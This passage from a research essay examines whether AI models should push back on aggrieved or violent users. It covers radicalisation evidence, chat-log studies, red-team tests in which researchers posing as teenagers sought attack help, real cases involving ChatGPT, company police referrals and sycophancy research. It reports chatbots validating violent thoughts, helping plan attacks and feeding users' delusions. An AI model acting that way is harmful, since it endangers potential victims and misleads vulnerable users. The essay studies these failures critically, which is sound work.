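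The two results are compatible. Everyone in the school comparison had a plan, so what mattered was whether anyone found out. Among the sovereign citizens, many of the non-violent offenders probably had no plan to reveal. Leakage is a sign of danger when a person's intentions are unknown, and it gives others a chance to stop an attack that is already planned. This matters for AI assistants too, because some people now disclose violent thoughts to chatbots.

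The same review describes a comparison of 33 North American terrorists with 23 people who had been a national security concern and whom professionals had managed without an attack. The groups differed on half of the 18 signs. This is close to the comparison needed to judge interventions, but the professionals may have succeeded partly because these 23 people were less dangerous to start with.

Seldon writes that people whose worrying behaviour went unreported were 16 times more likely to become active shooters than those reported to the authorities. The summary does not identify the comparison group, and how it was chosen could account for much of the difference. People who never attack anyone usually come to the FBI's attention because somebody reported them. If the comparison drew on FBI files, nearly all the non-attackers would have been reported because of how they were selected, and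 reporting would appear to prevent attacks even if it had no effect.

Reporting also works only if something useful follows. In many countries, the authorities refer people who worry them to case-management programmes, such as Britain's Channel, which draw up a plan of support for each person. In *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a plan for a review of such work, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2023) note that previous reviews found the evidence behind counter-radicalisation programmes weak. They also cite programmes that included case management and were effective against gang and other violence, so the approach is plausible, but its value against extremism remains unclear.

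Some attackers give no usable warning. Robert Bowers, who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, posted often on the social network Gab but avoided stating violent intentions until his last post, about a minute before he went in. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, counts that post as his only leakage, meaning disclosure of an intent to attack. Readers could have disputed his opinions for months beforehand, but he had announced no plan for them to report.

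### Ties, supervision and company

Larger studies let us compare some of the other kinds of resistance. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from democratic countries. It separated radical attitudes (support for violence in the name of a cause) from radical behaviour (involvement in such violence). For each factor, it calculated an average correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means people with more of the factor tended to be less radical.

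The table lists the factors related to social friction. The second column groups them by kind of resistance, which is an interpretation because Wolfowicz and colleagues did not classify them that way.

| Factor | Kind of resistance it comes closest to | Radical attitudes | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents show interest, give praise and know where their child is | Caring attention; noticing | −0.10 | −0.06 |
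| Parents supervise closely | Noticing | −0.12 | no estimate |
| Support from other people | Caring attention | −0.12 | no estimate |
| Attachment to school | Something to lose | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Marriage | Something to lose | −0.04 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Recent job loss | Loss of something to lose | no estimate | 0.37 |
| Friends from other groups | Possibly contradiction | −0.09 | no estimate |
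| Friends mostly of similar background | Possibly a lack of contradiction | 0.31 | no estimate |
| Friends who support or engage in deviance | Company that may reward violence | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Belief in a duty to obey the law | None; a restraint the person already accepts | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Most of the protective ties are only weakly associated with radical behaviour. In a sample where half the people had used radical violence and half had involved parents, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of those with involved parents had used violence, against 53% of the others. For attachment to school, the figures would be about 44% and 56%. The invented example in which someone had challenged 60 non-attackers and 20 attackers corresponds to a correlation of about −0.41. The strongest protective factor for radical behaviour in the review, belief in a duty to obey the law, has a correlation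 of −0.22.

Having friends who support or engage in deviance correlates with violence at 0.30, a much stronger association than good company has with the absence of violence. This is consistent with Sageman's account of friends who join terrorist groups together, though people who already favoured violence may have sought out such friends. Previous imprisonment has the highest correlation of all, at 0.63.

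Among the measures of social ties, job loss stands out, with an association of 0.37 with radical behaviour, as Hirschi's theory would predict. However, this estimate rests on only two results, which differed considerably, and it doesn't show how much of the association comes from losing a restraint and how much from gaining a grievance. Marriage had no clear association with radical behaviour, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for other ties.

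These correlations do not establish causes. Of the 206 samples in the review, 186 measured people at a single point in time. A teenager who turns to extremism may lose interest in school, which would produce the same negative correlation as a school that keeps teenagers out of extremism. Evidence on behaviour is especially limited. Only 12 studies of behaviour compared terrorists with other people, five with the general population and seven with non-violent radicals. The rest of the evidence came from people who reported their own violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that correlations may help to assess risk but are not enough to show that changing a factor would change the outcome.

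Research on families supports the same conclusion. In 2022, Zych and Nasaescu published a review of 33 studies with 148,081 participants. Radicalisation had a correlation of about −0.06 with family commitment and about −0.05 with family size. The correlations were much larger for having extremist relatives (about 0.26) and for having parents who taught mistrust of other cultures (0.27). Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and Zych and Nasaescu could not determine which factors were causes. They found no eligible study that tested whether working with families reduces radicalisation.

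### What this leaves for disagreement

None of the 101 factors that Wolfowicz and colleagues examined records whether anyone disagreed with the person, for example by telling him that his grievance was unfounded. Researchers have measured whether parents were involved, whether friends were deviant and whether a job had ended. The factor that matters most to the proposal to train assistants to disagree is therefore missing from these studies.

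A few factors come close to measuring exposure to opposing views. The figure is negative for friends from other groups (−0.09) and positive for friends of similar background (0.31, from only three samples), which matches the pattern Puigvert and colleagues reported. People with varied friends presumably hear more opposing views, but the figures could equally reflect affection for people in the other group.

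Family conflict, by contrast, was associated with more radicalisation in Zych and Nasaescu's review (0.11). This does not show that arguing with an extremist son makes matters worse, because the family may be fighting about money or a divorce rather than politics, and his extremism may be the cause of the fighting. But the result counts somewhat against the view that more friction at home protects people, because conflict is the closest measure of friction in the review. Zych and Nasaescu also describe interviews in which parents of radicalised children often lacked the skills and strategies to cope. They suggest that failing to react might let radicalisation continue, which would favour some response from parents, but not necessarily an argument.

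The evidence on attitudes better indicates what an assistant might dispute with a user. A sense of injustice correlated only weakly with radical attitudes (0.08) and somewhat more with radical behaviour (0.15). Accepting justifications for deviant acts had a correlation of 0.32 with radical attitudes, and belief in a duty to obey the law had one of −0.55. Part of this is nearly true by definition, because someone who thinks people must always obey the law can hardly approve of terrorism. Still, the Barcelona experiment on willingness to fight supported disputing what a grievance justifies rather than the grievance itself, and these correlations add a little to that support.

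The case for noticing and reporting is currently stronger than the case for disagreement. Plots that leak are stopped more often, and the mechanism is clear, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Social ties and supervision are weakly associated with less radicalisation, and it is unclear how much of that association is causal. No one has tested whether disagreement itself prevents violence. To do so, researchers would need to follow people with similar grievances and record who argued with them, about what, and at what stage, before anyone knew which of them would attack. Because attacks are so rare, researchers would need a very large study or would have to measure a more common outcome, such as threats or assaults.

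## How chatbots have responded to aggrieved and violent users

Chatbot conversations usually leave a written record, which arguments between friends about a grievance rarely do. Researchers who obtain the logs can read what an aggrieved person wrote and how the chatbot replied, without relying on police files or relatives' memories. Outsiders have seen few such logs so far, and most of those come from conversations that went badly.

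### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Where the records identified the model, it was GPT-4o about 81% of the time. Because the sample was selected in this way, it can show how conversations go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

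A language model labelled every message and marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two of the researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. They checked messages about suicide and self-harm the same way and confirmed 69. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages. A single message could be followed by several of these responses, or none.

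| Chatbot's response | After violent thoughts about others | After thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the act | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 33.3% | 9.9% |

An early version of the paper gives the figure for encouragement of violence as 17% in one sentence and as a third elsewhere. The 17% is probably the figure for discouragement, used there by mistake. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), summarising the version published at a conference, give 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement.

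Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The researchers confirmed the users' violent messages by hand, but they had the language model label the replies. When they checked a sample of its labels, human readers agreed with the label on only three of the ten messages it had marked as encouraging violence. Agreement was also three in ten for discouraging violence and for validating violent feelings. If the model made mistakes as often on the replies in the table, the true rate of encouragement would be closer to 10% than to a third. Only two of the 19 people sent five or more violent messages, so a few conversations may also have strongly influenced the result. Jared Moore, who led the study, called such exchanges "edge cases" within the sample, according to Futurism.

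The difference between the chatbots' responses to self-harm and to violence is better established. They discouraged self-harm more than three times as often as they discouraged violence, and labelling errors probably don't explain the gap, because human readers confirmed seven in ten of the labels for discouraging self-harm. The gap may be because developers put more work into how chatbots respond to suicidal users after several widely reported deaths.

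A chatbot can reasonably accept that someone is furious while rejecting what he wants to do about it. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients if the listener handles it sensitively. Worryingly, the chatbots in these logs often seem to have validated users' fury without rejecting their plans.

In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. It advised him to wait, but it also accepted his grievance and endorsed the violence.

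### Tests with pretend attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, which included school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help. In one scenario, the boy opened with a grievance, saying he was sick of bullies and asking how to make them regret messing with him.

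Of 720 chatbot responses, about 75% gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in every case, Meta AI in 97% of cases and ChatGPT in 61%. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

The test recorded whether a chatbot refused to help separately from whether it discouraged violence. My AI usually refused, but only Claude regularly discouraged violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine did so about 5% of the time on average. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases, or 68%, so it must have discouraged violence without refusing in at least a few cases.

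In a refusal quoted by Gizmodo, Claude pointed out that the user had moved from revenge on bullies to past attacks and then to a particular school. It said that it had serious concerns about his intentions and listed crisis services, but it did not dispute that he had been bullied. This was warranted disagreement about a plan, and it required Claude to connect several messages that looked less alarming separately. An instruction to oppose the user's views would not have helped Claude make that connection, and might have led it to question the bullying instead.

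OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model. The results warrant caution because the users were not real, the conversations were short, and some of the "help" was information that anyone could look up. Every scenario also involved a would-be attacker, so a chatbot that refused everybody would have got a perfect score, and the test could not measure how many hunters, novelists or frightened pupils a stricter chatbot would turn away.

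However, these flaws do not explain why the chatbots scored so differently. All ten faced the same scenarios, yet Perplexity helped every time and Claude usually refused. Developers could evidently build chatbots that refused more often than most did in late 2025.

In April 2026, a reporter for the American magazine Mother Jones ran a smaller test, pretending to plan a mass shooting with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave praise and extensive advice, and later became cautious again. One reporter's test of one chatbot can't show how often such failures happen, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI told the reporter that it had already strengthened its safeguards, but declined to answer questions about the test.

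A threat assessor with decades of experience, quoted in the article, read the whole exchange and was troubled that a potential attacker could get guidance "without any real questioning or pushback". He also said nothing in ChatGPT's replies supported any mixed feelings the person might have. In his experience, young attackers are often deeply unsure about going through with an attack. He recommends asking what is wrong, showing care and, at the right moment, urging the person to tell an adult. ChatGPT's occasional reminders to be safe and legal did none of this.

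His version of pushback begins with a question and sides with the part of the person that does not want to attack, rather than arguing against their views. CCDH's scores for help and discouragement do not measure whether an assistant does this, although it could be measured.

### What chatbots contributed to real violence

Several people who committed or threatened violence had used ChatGPT beforehand. The main cases below come from Security Management and from Mother Jones's April 2026 reporting. In these accounts, only the Pittsburgh case had led to a conviction, and the man's guilty plea establishes what he did but not how ChatGPT affected him.

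| Case | What is established | What is alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking, Pittsburgh | A man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women | Court documents describe him as relying on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking; its effect on him is unclear |
| Killing in Connecticut, August 2025 | A man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself | A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled paranoid beliefs, including that she had tried to poison him |
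| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | Two people died and six were injured; chat logs obtained by journalists contain suicidal thoughts and questions related to the attack | The accused had not been convicted when these reports appeared; nobody knows whether he would have attacked without ChatGPT |
| Shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, February 2026 | An 18-year-old killed eight people and then died by suicide; OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier | Families allege that ChatGPT helped with the planning; the chats that led to the ban were not public in April 2026 |

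A more recent lawsuit concerns a woman in North Carolina. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that her husband was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing, and that it then drew up a plan for killing him.

The main suspected problem in the Connecticut and North Carolina cases is that the chatbots agreed with their users. If the allegations are true, the users' grievances were based on events that had not happened, so the chatbots would have needed to dispute both the events and what the grievances were supposed to justify. But a chatbot cannot easily tell a delusion about an abusive husband from a true report of one, and wrongly contradicting someone who is being abused could seriously harm them. Psychiatrists also define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence, so contradiction alone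 may achieve little even when the chatbot is right.

In the Florida State case, ChatGPT's more obvious contribution was information. According to the logs, it answered a practical question about a gun minutes before the shooting. The accused could perhaps have found the answer elsewhere, but ChatGPT gave it to him immediately and without asking why he wanted it. In the logs, he also expressed loneliness and a belief that women hated him, and better replies to those messages might have made a difference earlier.

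Agreement and information may be hard to separate in practice. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people got technical information from a chatbot. He thought that getting it made them feel powerful, and that this reinforced their thinking. If he is right, a chatbot can make someone feel more capable of carrying out a plan without ever praising it, and removing the flattery but not the help would solve only part of the problem.

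In some cases, the chatbot may also have made no difference. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by the spring of 2026, so some attackers would have used it even if it had no effect on violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment and contact with the police. One leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, while several others said chatbots could speed up violent thinking and planning.

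This research, like the research on attackers' friends and families, lacks a comparison group. Only the AI companies have the logs of aggrieved users who never attacked anyone. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

### What an assistant can do that friends do

If the dismissed warehouse worker types his complaint to an assistant instead of calling his sister, the assistant can contradict him as she would. But its only information about the stock records and the supervisor comes from what he writes.

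A chatbot can also refuse to help, and a well-trained one might hold firm where a friend might give in to pleading or be afraid to say no. But the worker can get around its refusal by trying another chatbot or opening another account. A friend's refusal may be harder to get around if the friend owns the only car within reach. OpenAI discovered only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the attacker had a second account. One company's refusal therefore protects people much less when most of its competitors help, as they did in the CCDH test.

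Assistants are poorly suited to causing delay because they answer within seconds at any hour, but developers can build in pauses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. OpenAI also said that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that people could misuse. Ending a chat might interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but it might also cut off the only conversation in which the person is talking about it. The rejected men in the Barcelona ball game are a reason not to dismiss that risk.

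An assistant can hardly give the worker something to lose. His daughter's football team needs its coach, and his sister might never speak to him again, but the assistant doesn't depend on him and loses nothing if he goes to prison. Some users do feel attached to chatbots, and all 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study expressed friendship or romantic interest towards one. But the attachment did not clearly restrain anyone, and sometimes it seems to have created a grievance. Participants worried that companies would erase "their" chatbots, and Moore and colleagues thought these fears fuelled delusions about the developers. The man who wanted revenge for his AI girlfriend wanted to kill because of his strong attachment to her.

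An assistant can imitate caring attention by asking what is wrong, remembering the answer and encouraging the worker to call his neighbour, but it cannot keep him company in person or notice that he has stopped eating unless he mentions it. The threat assessor who reviewed the Mother Jones test saw no evidence that current chatbots could respond adequately to someone in this situation. An assistant that responds attentively could also make the worker less inclined to call the people who would notice more.

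Referring him to a crisis service can get round some of these limits by putting him in touch with a person, but only if he calls. Many participants in Moore and colleagues' study were in crisis repeatedly while using chatbots, and the researchers infer that giving people crisis line numbers may not work for everyone.

Assistants may have their greatest advantage over friends in noticing danger. People now disclose violent thoughts to chatbots at length, and those disclosures are a form of leakage. Members of the public might see a worrying post on social media and report it, but usually only the company can see a private chat, and even the company may not look. Mother Jones reports that AI companies often sell business plans by promising to examine customers' chats only in exceptional circumstances, an arrangement one industry source called "a total blind spot". It also reports that more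 than nine million people use ChatGPT through such plans.

### Reporting users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. The company banned the account. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that this looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the person to use another chatbot.

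OpenAI described its policy publicly that August. A small team would review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. To respect users' privacy, the company would not refer those at risk of harming only themselves.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts. It said that a user might pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. It also said that mental health and behavioural experts would help assess difficult cases, and that it would now report an account like the one it had banned. The change makes sense, because people who disclose violent thoughts often disclose only part of what they intend. But nobody can say whether a report in June 2025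 would have prevented the shooting. The local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, and had confiscated guns from the home and later returned them.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline for comparison. With 800 million users, that is roughly one referral for every four million people. We do not know how many of the people referred were dangerous, how many got help, or how many dangerous users the company missed. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could answer some of these questions if it includes outcomes.

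Other companies report users too. Meta, which also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about potential school attacks. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported Claude users to the police, and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for doing so. In one case, the user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a woman in Florida now faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Her case shows that a disclosure can have serious consequences for the user, although a charge is not a finding of guilt.

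Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms". Even an accurate system would do so, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and ten of them will attack someone this year. A system that flagged nine of the ten, and wrongly flagged only one in every 10,000 of the others, would flag about 10,000 people who were not going to attack anyone. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would go on to attack someone. Human reviewers can rule out some of the false alarms, but they have only the chats to go on, while a professional threat-assessment team can also talk to a person's school, family or employer.

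It is hard to judge which users to report to the authorities. A teenager in Texas, for example, spent hours discussing fantasies with ChatGPT about shooting his teachers and classmates. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, the Wall Street Journal reported, and the company knows of no violence he has committed since. His chats may have looked as alarming as those of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so a rule strict enough to flag the attacker might well have sent the police to the teenager too.

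That would not necessarily have been a mistake. Someone who fantasises for hours about killing his classmates probably needs help even if he would never do it, so the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who responds. A visit from a counsellor might do him good, but armed police could frighten his family, leave him with a criminal record or give him a new grievance. Referrals can also lead to too little action, as the warnings before the Lewiston shooting did.

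Privacy matters for preventing violence as well as for its own sake. If users learn that a company may pass their words to the police, some of those with violent thoughts will stop mentioning them, and the assistant will have no chance to discourage them from acting. Moore and colleagues suggest an alternative that might reduce this problem, in which trained crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation themselves. They propose exploring this option but do not report a trial of it.

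## Kinds of deliberate disagreement and how they are trained

The dismissed warehouse worker might write to an assistant that his supervisor planted the missing stock, that nobody stood up for him after nine years, and that the supervisor deserves to lose everything too. A developer who wants the assistant to push back has to decide what should trigger an objection and which part of the message it should address. The invented replies below show how much these choices matter.

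| Style | What makes the assistant object | A possible reply to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted disagreement | Its assessment differs from the user's | "I can't tell from here whether he planted it. If he did, he wronged you badly. I still think it would be wrong to hurt him for it." |
| Open questioning | Nothing; it asks and takes no position | "What happened on the day they accused you? And what do you mean by 'lose everything'?" |
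| Labelled devil's advocacy | The user or developer asks for the other side, and the assistant says it is playing a role | "Let me argue his side for a minute, whether or not it's right. He may have found the stock where he says he did." |
| Disagreement at a set rate | A quota, whatever the merits of the case | "I disagree. Your supervisor was probably just doing his job." |
| Antagonistic AI | A design that opposes or provokes the user on purpose | "Nine years, and not one person spoke up for you. Have you wondered why?" |

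Warranted disagreement is in the table only for comparison. Open questioning is a borderline case. It asserts nothing, so the assistant can do it without knowing what happened in the warehouse, and the threat assessor who reviewed the Mother Jones test recommended starting with it. In the other three styles, the assistant opposes the user whether or not its own assessment calls for it. An objection made to fill a quota can have the same wording as a warranted one, so the worker could not tell them apart from a single reply.

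### When disagreement is warranted

Agreement can be honest too, so researchers need a way to tell when it is not. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a leading question. The response shifts towards the cue. The shift makes the response less sound, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined, so warmth alone does not count. A cue can distort an assistant's judgement just as much in the other direction, for instance if the worker's anger leads the assistant to doubt a story it would otherwise have believed.

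Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took Reddit quarrels in which the top-ranked comment had blamed the poster and gave each one to models twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. For each quarrel, a model scored 1 if it blamed the poster more in the neutral version, 0 if less, and ½ if its verdict stayed the same. An average of 0.5 means posters gained nothing overall by telling the story themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, while the open model Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56.

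These results are more encouraging than those for older models, which cleared both sides of a quarrel about half the time, but the tests are different. A neutral account still includes only the facts the poster chose to mention, so the test cannot show whether a model would side with the supervisor if he told the story. Isley and colleagues also warn that their result covers only one kind of deference. But if a model already reaches the same verdict whoever tells the story, training it to disagree more would make it harsher on its users than on anyone else.

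In *Antagonistic AI* (2024), Cai, Arawjo and Glassman ask what people might gain from systems that are disagreeable, rude or confrontational. Antagonism can be adversarial (the system competes against the user), argumentative (it opposes the user's ideas) or personal (it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character). Only the argumentative kind resembles what supporters of social friction want.

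The evidence for benefits is thin. One of the researchers got better ideas from a bot that harshly criticised everything, but another got a reply from Llama 2 calling quitting smoking "a stupid idea". A two-hour workshop with 17 people then produced designs for imaginary products, and nobody tested their effects. Cai and colleagues set conditions for responsible use. Users must agree to the antagonism and be able to stop it, and it must suit their state of mind. The system must also explain its purpose or present the exchange as something like role-play. A furious man who came for sympathy has not agreed to antagonism. He could reasonably ask for harsh criticism of a letter before sending it to his old employer, but that is very different from a developer imposing a harsh critic on him.

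### Why a set rate fails

Suppose users are wrong in 40 of every 100 disputes they bring to an assistant. An assistant that follows its own assessment might object in 80% of the cases where the user is wrong and 10% of the cases where the user is right. It would then make 32 deserved objections and 6 undeserved ones, so when it objects, the user is wrong about 84% of the time.

A second assistant objects 30% of the time, regardless of whether the user is right. It opposes 12 of the 40 users who are wrong and 18 of the 60 who are right, so only 40% of its objections are deserved. Because 40% of all users are wrong, an objection gives users no information about whether they are wrong. Raising the quota to 60% or 90% would not help, because the assistant would still object to both groups at the same rate.

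In general:

odds that the user is wrong after an objection = odds before × (rate of objecting to users who are wrong ÷ rate of objecting to users who are right)

For the assistant that follows its assessment, the ratio in brackets is 8. For any fixed quota, it is 1.

A developer is more likely to add disagreement to a reasonably good assistant than to replace its judgement with a quota. Suppose the developer starts with the assistant that follows its own assessment and makes it object in half of the 62 cases where it would have agreed.

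| Assistant | Objections to 40 users who are wrong | Objections to 60 users who are right | Share of objections deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own assessment | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Objects 30% of the time regardless | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Follows its own assessment, then objects in half of the remaining cases | 36 | 33 | 52% |

With the added disagreement, the assistant objects to four more users who are wrong, but also to 27 more who are right. This makes every objection weaker evidence that the user is wrong, including those the assistant would have made anyway.

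Real disputes are harder to judge because people disagree about who is wrong. Isley and colleagues had participants judge quarrels in which both the top Reddit comment and a sampled model had blamed the poster. The participants thought the poster was not at fault 27% of the time. This disagreement makes it hard to measure how good any assistant's objections are, but it does not support a quota, because a quota ignores the facts under any standard of right and wrong.

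### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A developer might reply that even a mistaken objection is useful if it makes the user think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that dissent makes people in groups think, and she tested whether an assigned dissenter has the same effect as a sincere one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives a first-person account of two of her experiments.

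In the earlier experiment, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the rest of the group were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum. Her arguments were the same whether participants believed that she held this view or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of what they already believed.

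Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted the solutions people proposed for a management problem. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the case she was making, and one known to believe it. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any of the three advocates. Asking someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit, even when everyone knew that she believed what she said. One explanation, given in *Spirituality & Health*, is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot persuade a role-player to change position.

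These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether people reached better decisions, and the participants had no personal grievance. Still, the findings pose a problem for training assistants to disagree. An assistant that labels itself a devil's advocate is honest, but it resembles the advocates who failed. Without the label, it would pass off an assigned view as its own. If a company announced that it had trained its assistant to object, users might also discount the assistant's sincere objections, as participants seem to have done with the advocate who believed her own case.

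### AI devil's advocates in groups

In recent experiments, an AI has played the role. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of four people. In each group, the researchers steered three "seniors" towards a safe option and one "junior" towards an ambitious one. In some discussions, an AI posted a counterargument to the majority every eight turns, phrased as a question where possible. Juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part. But across the experiment, the groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

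In other discussions, juniors could also send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to protect the juniors, but the juniors' average rating of how safe they felt to speak fell to 3.17, from 4.25 without any AI. Some said in interviews that the group had dismissed their points, and a senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." People seem to have taken sincere human objections less seriously when they appeared to come from an AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also describes a junior who felt less isolated when an AI dissented, and another who doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

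*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result. In its experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the right candidate only by sharing them. An AI facilitator that did not know the answer helped some of the groups, and 56.5% of these agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

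After each message, a model rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The facilitator stepped in only if a score exceeded 70. Devil's advocacy scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives. Because the facilitator combined all three techniques, and nearly every participant received a summary, the experiment cannot show whether devil's advocacy contributed to the improvement.

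The worker's situation is also different, since he is alone with the assistant and only he has the facts. But an assistant could time its disagreement as the facilitator does, instead of following a quota. It could step in when a user has skipped part of the reasoning, for example by moving from a complaint to a plan for revenge without considering an appeal or a lawyer. It could do this without knowing whether the supervisor was guilty.

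### Instructing an assistant to disagree

The cheapest way to make an assistant disagree is to tell it to in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a milder instruction, which told models not to be sycophantic. They gave six models contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark suggesting that the answer was yes or no. The remark contained no evidence. Their score compares how often a model says yes in the two cases:

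S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of yes answers when the user leans towards no)

A model that answers yes 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second has a score of about 0.6. A score of zero means the user's opinion has no effect, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from the user's opinion.

The instruction reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to side against users on these questions, and the instruction strengthened that tendency. The instruction helped least when users sounded most certain, as people with a bitter grievance often do.

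Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that taught the models to check what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero, although Claude Haiku became even more inclined to disagree with users. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested for this, still responded to real evidence. The models only had to give a final answer of yes or no, so the method may work less well in a long conversation about a sacking.

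Bhalla and Gligorić report that *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois et al., 2026) found models to be much more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and that writing in the first person makes this worse. The worker's message is a first-person statement, so an assistant might judge it more fairly by first restating it as a question, such as "Does a false accusation justify ruining someone's life?"

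Instructions about tone can also change a model's judgement. Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, which meant showing that they understood the user's perspective even where they disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 means no deference to the person telling the story, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote their answer first and then reworded it without changing the verdict, they became much more receptive and their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A developer who wants answers that are both frank and receptive could therefore have the assistant reach its verdict before it chooses its tone.

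### Rewarding disagreement

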